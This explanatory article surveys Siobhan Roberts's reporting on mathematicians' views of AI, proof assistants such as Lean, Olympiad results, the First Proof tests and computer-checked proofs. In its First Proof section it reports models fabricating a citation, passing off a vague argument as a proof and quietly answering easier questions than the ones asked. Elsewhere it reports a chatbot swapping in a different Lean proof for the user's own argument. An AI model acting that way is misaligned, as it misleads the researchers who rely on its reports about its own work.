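# Mathematicians on AI reasoning and proof in Siobhan Roberts's reporting

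## Siobhan Roberts's articles and the ideas they assume

Siobhan Roberts is a Canadian science journalist who writes about mathematics and mathematicians, often for The New York Times. She earned a degree in history at Queen's University in Ontario and then one in journalism, and she is not a mathematician. Her books include *King of Infinite Space* (2006), a biography of the geometer Donald Coxeter that won the Mathematical Association of America's Euler Book Prize, and *Genius at Play* (2015), a biography of John Conway, the mathematician who invented the Game of Life.

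Since 2023 Roberts has reported on what mathematicians think of artificial intelligence (AI). Her interviewees disagree about the value of having a computer check a proof, which is a chain of logical steps showing that a mathematical statement must be true. They also disagree about whether high scores on mathematical tests show that an AI system reasons, and about whether AI is a collaborator or a threat. Roberts mostly leaves these judgments to them, so a reader needs to know whom she asked and when. The date matters because AI advanced so quickly in these years that some of the judgments held for only a few months.

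### The articles in order

Six Times articles carry most of this reporting.

- *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (July 2, 2023) grew out of a workshop on machine-assisted proofs that mathematicians and computer scientists held in Los Angeles that February.
- *A.I.'s Latest Challenge: the Math Olympics* (January 17, 2024) came out in the week when the computer scientist Trieu Trinh, who had just defended his doctoral dissertation, published AlphaGeometry, a system for solving competition geometry problems, in the journal *Nature*.
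- *Move Over, Mathematicians, Here Comes AlphaProof* (July 25, 2024) marked Google DeepMind's announcement that two of its systems had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students.
- *In Seattle, a Convergence of 5,444 Mathematical Minds* (January 28, 2025) covered the Joint Mathematics Meetings, the world's largest gathering of mathematicians, which had taken "Mathematics in the Age of A.I." as its official theme.
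- *These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test* (February 7, 2026) followed the launch of First Proof, a test of AI with questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research.
- *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (June 2, 2026) appeared on the day that 16 researchers issued the Leiden Declaration, a statement on the risks of AI to mathematics.

Roughly the first third of the Seattle article concerns AI, but that part is substantial. The rest covers crocheted sculpture, unusual dice and a denim skirt with a hyperbolic pattern. Bryna Kra, then president of the American Mathematical Society, told Roberts that she had meant the theme as a "wake-up call", and asked what it would mean to have AI as a co-author.

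Other Times reporters, including Cade Metz, also cover AI and mathematics, and it is easy to confuse their work with Roberts's. The Marginal Revolution blog post *From Google DeepMind (it's happening)* (2024) placed her headline "Move Over, Mathematicians" beside "A.I. Can Write Poetry, but It Struggles With Math", the headline of a separate Times article from three days earlier.

Headlines have shaped the reception of Roberts's work more than they should have. In June 2026, an essayist in Boston Review cited "AI Is Coming for Mathematics, Too" as an example of the public being told repeatedly that mathematics will be the next thing to fall to AI. That is a fair comment on the title, but the article includes several people who expected nothing of the sort, which a reader of the essay would not guess. The AlphaProof article also goes by a milder title, *Hello, AlphaProof!*.

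### From survey to conversation

The 2023 article is a reported survey of people with quite different stakes in AI's role in mathematics. Roberts quotes or paraphrases seven of them even in the shortened version that an Indian newspaper later ran as *Who will tell Euclid?* Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, directs a center for formal mathematics funded by a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist formerly at Google, predicted in 2019 that a computer system would match or exceed the best human problem-solvers within a decade, and in 2022 he moved the date up to 2026. Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal (the most prestigious prize in mathematics) in 2018, had no interest in using AI at the time but wanted students to know that their field was going to change a lot.

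Google DeepMind announced its AlphaProof result in 2024, and Roberts quotes two people from the company near the top of her article about it. Alex Davies calls the result a "massive breakthrough". Pushmeet Kohli, the vice president of research, calls it a "phase transition" in the use of AI in mathematics, but grants that the systems had not solved everything.

By 2026 Roberts had largely switched to edited conversations. The First Proof article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted in March, consists of her introduction and a conversation with Mohammed Abouzaid, Lauren Williams, Tamara Kolda and Martin Hairer. All four were among the project's authors, and none had ties to AI companies. The June article has much the same format, but features critics instead of testers.

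An article's form determines how much space each person gets. In a survey, the reporter can put a doubter next to an enthusiast and let the reader compare them, but each gets only a few lines. Interviewees in a conversation have room to build an argument, and nobody contradicts them. Hairer likens some of the AI output to a paper by "a bad undergraduate student", and the conversation includes no reply from OpenAI or Google, although the team had run its preliminary tests on their models. The format also lets Williams explain at length how she divides research into parts and why First Proof tests only one of them, which no survey would have had room for.

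The greater share of sceptical voices in 2026 is poor evidence that mathematicians in general had grown more sceptical, because Roberts had picked people who were testing or criticizing AI and given them nearly all the space.

In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, the mathematician Michael Harris found the tone of several articles from February 2026 markedly different from usual. He explained the change by saying that the media had "for once" been able to report on an AI and mathematics project that the industry did not sponsor. He named Roberts's interviews among the coverage, and his explanation fits her articles well. In 2024 she reported what a company had announced about its own systems, and in February 2026 she reported what outsiders had found when they tried such systems themselves.

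### From Euclid to the four-color theorem

Roberts opened the 2023 article with a 17th-century portrait of Euclid, dishevelled and holding his treatise in grimy hands. She wanted to present AI as the latest in a long history of attempts to settle what counts as a proof. The later articles take that history for granted.

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, was the model of mathematical argument for more than 2,000 years. Avigad told Roberts that Euclid began with "almost poetic" definitions and then proved things so that each step "clearly follows" from what came before. People always complained that some of the steps treated as obvious were not.

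The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* has a famous gap. Euclid sets out to build a triangle with three equal sides on a given line segment AB. He draws one circle centered at A that passes through B, and another centered at B that passes through A. He then joins a point C where the circles cross to both ends of the segment. AC equals AB because both are radii of the first circle, and BC equals AB because both are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal. But none of Euclid's axioms guarantees that the circles cross. The reader sees the circles cross in the picture and supplies the step without noticing.

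By the 20th century mathematicians no longer wanted to rest their subject on pictures and intuition, so they developed formal systems. A formal system has a fixed set of symbols, some starting statements called axioms, and mechanical rules for writing down new statements. One such rule allows "Q" to be written after "P" and "if P then Q". A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A computer program can check a proof line by line against the rules because doing so requires no understanding of P or Q.

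Computers entered a famous proof in 1976 by another door. The four-color theorem states that four colors suffice to fill in any map so that no two neighboring regions share a color. Roberts calls it the first major theorem that anyone proved with the help of "computational brute force". The proof, by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois, works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take one with the fewest regions.
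2. Appel and Haken showed that every such map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of nearly 2,000.
3. For each arrangement on the list, a computer verified that one could replace it with something smaller, color the smaller map with four colors, and turn that coloring into a four-coloring of the original.
4. The map therefore needs only four colors after all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

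No person could comfortably check the third step by hand, and some mathematicians disliked the proof for that reason.

Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem by arguing much of the case in ordinary mathematical prose and using a computer to work through a mass of cases. Roberts turns to the theorem straight after describing formal systems, which allowed people to translate mathematics into computer code, so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that their proof was formal. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof only in 2005, using a proof assistant, software that checks a formal proof step by step. A program that computes part of an argument gives a different kind of assurance from one that checks the whole argument, and the people Roberts interviews are mostly concerned with programs that check the whole argument.

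### The workshop at UCLA

Roberts's 2023 article draws on a February 2023 event about "machine-assisted proofs" at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. The event brought together mathematicians and computer scientists, a mix that Roberts describes as atypical. A box with a mechanical arm, the "raise-hand robot", sat in the front row and raised its hand whenever someone online had a question.

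The lead organizer was Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006. "It feels consequential," Tao told Roberts. He said mathematicians had begun to worry only in the past couple of years that AI might threaten the beauty of mathematics or mathematicians themselves. Having prominent people discuss it openly, he said, "kind of breaks the taboo". During a break, Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared AI to the gadgets people wear to manage their diet and sleep. He said the question was what machines can do for mathematicians, not what they will do to them.

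The article's practical discussion is mostly about proof assistants, especially Lean, an open-source program that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft. Chatbots were already famous by 2023, but they don't dominate the article as they do Roberts's later interviews. Research interests in the profession have also shifted since then. The Harvard Society of Fellows noted in *Former Junior Fellow Jacob Tsimerman Awarded Fields Medal* (2026) that Tsimerman, one of the four Fields medalists of July 2026, had worked in number theory until recently and was now changing his focus to AI.

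### Two kinds of AI

When Roberts writes that Lean relies on AI, she means "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or symbolic AI, which is quite unlike a chatbot. People write explicit rules, and the program follows them. For example, a symbolic program might have to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. It has a rule that lets it rewrite any even number as twice a whole number, so the two numbers become 2m and 2n. Ordinary algebra gives 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which is again twice a whole number. Anyone can inspect each step and the rule that allowed it.

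The method's weakness is finding the steps. If ten steps are legal at every point, a twenty-step proof is one of 10^20 possible sequences, far too many to try one by one.

In machine learning, developers build a network with a very large number of adjustable values instead of writing rules. They feed it examples, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the values so that the outputs fit the examples better. A network trained on enough sums would quite reliably answer "even" for the sum of two even numbers, because that is the pattern in the data, but it would not have proved that the sum is always even. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are machine-learning systems that developers train on huge amounts of text to produce more text. LLMs trained on enough mathematical writing can produce proofs as well as answers, though nothing in the training guarantees that a given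 step is valid.

AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a symbolic engine, and the two complement each other. *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*, published by Understanding AI, quotes DeepMind's explanation that language models quickly predict useful constructions but "often lack the ability to reason rigorously". The symbolic engine therefore carried out the deductions. Deirdre Haskell, director of the Fields Institute in Toronto, described a related plan to Roberts in Seattle. She wanted to use a theorem-proving program to build the equivalent of a textbook, a store of results from which AI systems could generate and verify harder proofs.

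In 2023 Roberts described machine learning as good at detecting patterns and poor at logical, step-by-step reasoning, which was reasonable at the time. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was harsher in his keynote lecture in Seattle in January 2025. He said that "the current state of machine learning is that it sucks" and that the field could not reproduce what a cat can do, let alone a mathematician. He thought that to reason and plan, a system would first need a model of the world from which it could predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs were the wrong route.

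LeCun may yet be right about cats, but his remark held for mathematics for sixteen months. On May 20, 2026, in the year Szegedy had named, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the proof innovative and the first historically significant one from an AI model, though human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks.

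## What a computer-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves unexplained

In Roberts's 2023 article, *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too*, Avigad says that proof assistants give today's mathematics a foundation, much as Euclid tried to do for the mathematics of his time. Once a program has checked a proof, the result goes into a library that other people can build on. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors.

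Roberts describes the checking only briefly, but a check's value depends on the details. A theorem about even numbers illustrates most of them.

### A small theorem in Lean

This is one way to state and prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
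  use m + n
  rw [hm, hn]
  ring
```

The first three lines are the statement. The symbol `ℕ` stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there exists". The second line is the assumption that a and b are each twice some number. The third line is the conclusion that a + b is also twice some number, k.

Everything after `by` is the proof. As the user types, Lean displays the goal, meaning whatever is still left to prove.

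1. The two `obtain` lines unpack the assumptions into particular numbers m and n, with a = 2m and b = 2n.
2. `use m + n` proposes m + n as the number k, so the goal becomes a + b = 2(m + n).
3. `rw [hm, hn]` replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, so the goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. `ring` proves that equation by ordinary algebra, and no goal remains.

`ring` is a tactic, a small program that fills in tedious steps, and it can expand (x + y)³ in one line. In *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard (2024) notes that doing this directly from the axioms is surprisingly long, because putting the eight terms in order requires applying the laws of addition and multiplication many times.

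Tactics are complicated enough to have bugs, but a bug in a tactic should not let a false theorem through. Tactics produce a fully spelled-out proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Course notes from MIT (2026) compare the spelled-out proof to a certificate in cryptography. The kernel checks the proof the same way whether a person, a tactic or an AI found it. If the user had proposed m + n + 1 in the second step, the final equation would have been false and Lean would have reported an error.

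One obvious way to cheat in Lean is to use `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal so that people can leave gaps and come back to them. Dan Abramov (2025) calls it "a lie" in *The Math Is Haunted*. Lean prints a warning wherever a proof depends on `sorry`, so this cheating is easy to spot.

### The "proof whiner"

Proof assistants reject steps that any human reader would accept, and Roberts reports that this has earned them the nickname "proof whiner". Tao ran into this problem in October 2023, when he formalized his own ten-page paper. Kevin Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that the hard parts were easy to formalize, but the simple parts took a surprising amount of work. Tao had to search Mathlib for the fact that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. His code also kept failing because he had not specified whether a "3" was a natural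 number or a real number. He had expected the work to take a week, but it took almost a month.

Heather Macbeth, then at Fordham University, told Roberts that the same fussiness is useful in teaching. In spring 2023 she ran a "bilingual" course in which students handed in homework in both Lean and prose. They found out immediately whether each step was right and whether the proof was finished, which she said gave them confidence.

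Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University had used an experimental proof assistant to formalize proofs she had already published with a co-author. She told Roberts that by the end she understood the proof far more deeply, because she had to think clearly enough to explain it to "a really dumb computer".

Formalization does not always bring understanding, although Riehl's account could suggest that it does. Johan Commelin led a team that formalized a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze, about which Scholze had some lingering doubts. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

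In 2026, AI took over much of the translating. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, largely on its own, producing the first complete formal proof of that theorem. Riehl learned by doing the translation, and nobody learns that way when AI does it instead.

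### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof proves the statement in the file, but it cannot check that this is the statement the author intended.

Subtraction is a standard trap in Lean. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, and −2 is not one, so Lean's designers made 3 − 5 equal 0. The claim that there are two different natural numbers whose difference is 0 is therefore an easy theorem in Lean, with 3 and 5 as the example, even though it is false on paper. The kernel will accept the proof because it is valid under Lean's definition of subtraction.

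Buzzard gives another example on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He states what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that for all natural numbers a, b and c, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement is well formed in Lean, but no proof of it will ever pass the kernel's check. An error that makes a statement false therefore tends to come to light when someone tries to prove it, so the dangerous errors are those that make a statement easier to prove than it should be.

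An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but many modern theorems take far more than two lines to state. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof counts as evidence because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

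Sometimes the code is about a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved each paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed it did.

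Even when the statements match, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe giving ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When the user requested that same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean never checked the argument that the user had supplied. The paper also reports mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the written proof and five in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it needs ordinary peer review. That seems right for anyone who wants to learn from the proof and not just know the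 result.

The kernel can also have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. The bug was formally reported three days later, and the developers fixed it within an hour, according to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The usual protection is to run the exported proof through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 such checkers, and he built one that comes with a formal proof of its reliability. He had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without someone asking it to.

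### Sure, proved, understood

A person can be sure that a statement is true without having a proof, or have a computer-checked proof without understanding why the statement is true. Two people in Roberts's 2023 article had been in these situations.

Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, was working with DeepMind when the team found a simple neural network that predicted a quantity he cared about with remarkable accuracy. He tried hard to find out why it worked, since an explanation might have become a theorem, but neither he nor anyone at DeepMind could. He had good evidence of a pattern but no proof or explanation.

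Roberts does not name the quantity. In a published project that may or may not be the same one, Williamson and DeepMind trained a network to predict Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are hard to compute, from graphs that are easy to compute. According to Buzzard, the researchers studied the network and saw that certain features of the graphs mattered most. That led them to a new formula and a new conjecture, which they checked in more than a million cases. The work did not settle the conjecture they had started from, but predictions that nobody could explain had helped them find where to look.

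Marijn Heule, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, uses SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. He calls the method "brute reasoning". In 2016 he, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used one to test whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, with a² + b² = c².

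"Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer" turns the problem into yes-or-no conditions. Each number has one unknown, whether it is red. Each triple, such as 3, 4, 5, gives two conditions, that at least one of its numbers is red and that at least one is not. The solver found a coloring that works for the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none works up to 7,825. There are 2^7825 possible colorings, too many to try one by one, so the solver ruled out huge families at a time. The record of its reasoning, which a separate program could check, filled 200 terabytes.

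Just before the 2023 workshop, Heule and his doctoral student Bernardo Subercaseaux finished another such proof, whose file Roberts puts at 50 terabytes. Their problem was to write a whole number in every square of an infinite grid so that any two copies of a number n are more than n steps apart. They showed that the smallest set that works is the numbers 1 to 15.

The answers are certain, but nobody can explain why the first coloring fails at exactly 7,825. Roberts recalls that *Nature* asked in 2016 whether this kind of proof really counts as mathematics. Heule defended such tools as necessary for problems beyond human reach. He has a point, since a proof without a short explanation is better than no proof, and a short explanation may not exist.

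In July 2026 Buzzard described the understanding that is missing. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, Eva Roytburg (2026) quotes him as saying that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that one could regenerate the result from the idea. For example, he knows without calculating that 131 times 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers cannot be even. Nobody can understand a 200-terabyte proof in this way.

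Roytburg was reporting that an AI model had just found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem, told her that one could check that the counterexample was correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Buzzard added that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, though four months later it produced something much longer.

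### Hairer's complaint and the Riemann hypothesis

Hairer objected to LLMs in February 2026 partly because he wanted a model he could trust. In Roberts's *These Mathematicians Are Putting A.I. to the Test*, which The Star reprinted, he says that the models "display absolute confidence" and that finding out whether they are right takes so much effort that it is "intellectually painful". He had also noticed that they gave a lot of detail on the easy parts of an argument and very little on the crux.

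The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test of how far formal checking meets that objection. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Andreas Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line in the complex plane, where the real part is 1/2. Hardly anyone doubted it. Christina Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that computers had already confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases, but checking individual cases, however many, cannot prove it.

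On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in it, on four grounds:

- The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
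- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, Breitner's among them, accepted the exported proof.

The first ground is about as good a safeguard against misstated theorems as anyone could ask for. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) formally stated the hypothesis well before there was a proof, so nobody could have written the statement to fit the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) describes his own checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

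Hairer's point about confidence therefore doesn't apply to computer-checked proofs, because the tone in which a model presents a proof makes no difference to the kernel. Checking still takes work, but computers now do most of it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 cores. Ordinary papers are much easier to check. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

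As for his complaint about the crux, a Lean proof must include every step, so it cannot skip the crux, but nothing distinguishes the crux from the millions of lines of routine detail around it. Pagel writes that no human has read the whole proof, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has started a guide with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of November 22 reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler-looking hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Tao ranks recent AI results by how "digested" they are, and Leo Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Tao puts this one at the far end of the scale.

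Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority" and he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. The piece was written a week before the Riemann proof, but by his standard nobody yet knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. That standard seems too strict, because anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and claims accepted on authority usually can't be tested that way. But he is right that rerunning a check is not the same as following an argument.

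Avigad told Roberts that formalization was a foundation for mathematics. In the later paper *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), he, Buzzard and colleagues are hopeful about what AI can contribute but alarmed by calls to formalize everything as fast as possible. They write that the effort, if done poorly, would more likely than not "do lasting damage".

### Faulty papers

Most papers come with no Lean code, and Hairer's complaint still applies to them. Roberts reports in *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* that by June 2026 journal editors were already complaining of a flood of plausible-looking AI-generated papers that turned out to be wrong in ways mathematicians find difficult to detect. The editors' complaint comes from the Leiden Declaration, which lists inaccuracy among the dangers of AI.

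AI can also help find mistakes. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. Torres notes that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

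## Whether high scores show mathematical reasoning

A computer can check that a proof is correct, but the check does not show how an AI system arrived at it. People who believe that such systems reason usually point to test scores. They argue that people need reasoning to solve the problems on these tests, so a system that solves them must be reasoning too. In Roberts's articles, reasoning mostly means working out a chain of valid steps that the solver did not already know.

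The argument's weak point is its premise about people. A pocket calculator finds that the square root of 7,921 is 89 without any of the reasoning a student would need. An AI system might also get its answers without such reasoning, if its training data contains the solution, it tries an enormous number of possibilities, or a person helps. A high score is good evidence of reasoning only if the test rules these out, and the early tests Roberts reported did so only partly.

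### School exams and Olympiads

In *A.I. Is Coming for Mathematics, Too* (July 2, 2023), Roberts reports that Minerva, an LLM that Google had trained further on mathematical papers, scored better than an average 16-year-old on high school mathematics exams. Its developers had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Minerva got about half the problems right on MATH, a benchmark of high school competition problems. The developers scored only the final answers. When they read the working behind some of the correct ones, they found mistakes, so a right answer from Minerva was weak evidence of reasoning.

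AlphaGeometry, the subject of *A.I.'s Latest Challenge: the Math Olympics* (January 17, 2024), had to produce whole proofs. Whenever its symbolic engine ran out of deductions, its language model proposed an extra point or line. In a triangle with equal sides AB and AC, for example, adding the midpoint D of BC is enough to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too.

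AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads, about as many as an average gold medalist would. It had learned from 100 million machine-generated examples and no human proofs, so it is unlikely to have memorized the solutions. Tao told Roberts that the results were surprisingly strong, but that tuning a system for Olympiad problems might not make it better at deep research. Michael Barany, a historian of mathematics at the University of Edinburgh, doubted that AlphaGeometry was much of a milestone, since the Olympiad tests something very different from most mathematicians' creative work.

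Six months later, AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry attempted the 2024 Olympiad. Roberts reports that they solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score, in a year when 58 of the 609 human contestants won gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

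AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean. A neural network suggested next steps and estimated how promising each was, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The search continued from the most promising positions until nothing was left to prove.

DeepMind trained the network on millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. Whenever the search found a proof or a disproof, training made the network more likely to choose the steps that had worked. The network could therefore ignore most of the possible sequences of steps, which are too numerous for a plain symbolic search. But people had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Some solutions also took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

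Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind surpassed these results in July 2025, reaching gold-medal level with solutions written in ordinary prose within the time limit. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad. The contest can no longer distinguish between the best systems. It also never resembled research very closely, because contestants know that every problem has a fairly short solution.

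### Ten questions from unpublished research

The ten questions in First Proof came up in its 11 authors' own work. Most were lemmas, small results needed on the way to a larger theorem. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the authors had already answered each question, in about five pages or less, but had not posted the answers online. They published the questions in early February with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later, so nobody could look them up in the meantime and the authors could not quietly change them.

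The team tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think in one-shot trials. Nobody pointed out mistakes or guided the models towards a better answer, although the team expected that such guidance would have helped.

Williams told Roberts, in the article that The Star reprinted, that research has three parts: choosing a big question, developing a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those and proving the answers correct. First Proof tested only the third part because it is the easiest to measure. An expert can mark the answer to a small, well-defined question much more easily than someone's choice of question. The paper's example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's new kind of dynamics.

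Several failures were answers to easier questions. Williams had asked for a random process whose long-run frequencies match a certain formula, and had ruled out processes that use the formula itself. The best answers did so anyway, with a standard recipe that builds such a process from any formula. Others replaced her polynomials with related ones for which she and two colleagues had already published a solution. Paul Nelson had asked for a single function that works in every case, but some answers gave a different function for each case, which is much easier and already known.

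In one run on Andrew Blumberg's question, the model made up a paper and cited it for the result. On Daniel Spielman's question, Gemini presented a vague argument as a proof, while ChatGPT wrote that it could not answer and gave a correct partial result.

Kolda told Roberts that her preliminary results were disappointing and that she had since revised her question. In comments released a week after Roberts's article, the team described the best answer to Kolda's question as correct and better than her own. It needed less computation because it used an idea she had missed. She searched for the idea and found it in an older paper, which the model had not cited.

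### From two problems to ten

The public models solved two of the ten questions. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that outside groups that linked several models to catch each other's errors solved only one more. OpenAI's internal model appeared to have solved five and Google's Aletheia six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies solved about eight, at least in part. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said this was better than he had expected, but that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

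First Proof took control of the testing in its next two rounds. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe running four systems in June. They gave each system 24 hours and allowed no human interaction. Referees graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. First Proof (2026) reported the October results for five systems.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
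|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | anyone | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the answers | mathematicians, informally | about 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Problems that some system solved | about 8, some only in part | 7 | 10 |

The rounds used different problems, so the bottom row is only a rough guide to progress. The June problems were harder than a random sample because the organizers had first tried them on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten. In October the best single system, ProofCouncil, solved nine. It is an academic team's harness, software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none.

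One of the June problems concerns weighted coins that each land heads with probability p and whose weights add up to 1. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights? The inequality fails for p = 0.6, because with two coins of equal weight, both must land heads to reach 0.6, and the probability of that is only 0.36. The two mathematicians who set the problem proved the inequality for extremely small p by connecting it with a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil did not find that connection but proved the inequality for p = 2/k, where k is any whole number from 6 up, by an argument that appeared to be new. The referees judged its work correct and "genuinely novel".

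### Other explanations for the scores

The February score of two out of ten is weak evidence about reasoning, because some answers, or parts of them, were already available. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet*, reports that the two correct answers from public models were to questions nine and ten. A nearly identical proof for the ninth already existed, and Kolda had found the main idea for the tenth in print. A sketch for the first question was on Hairer's website, but the models could not fill in its gaps.

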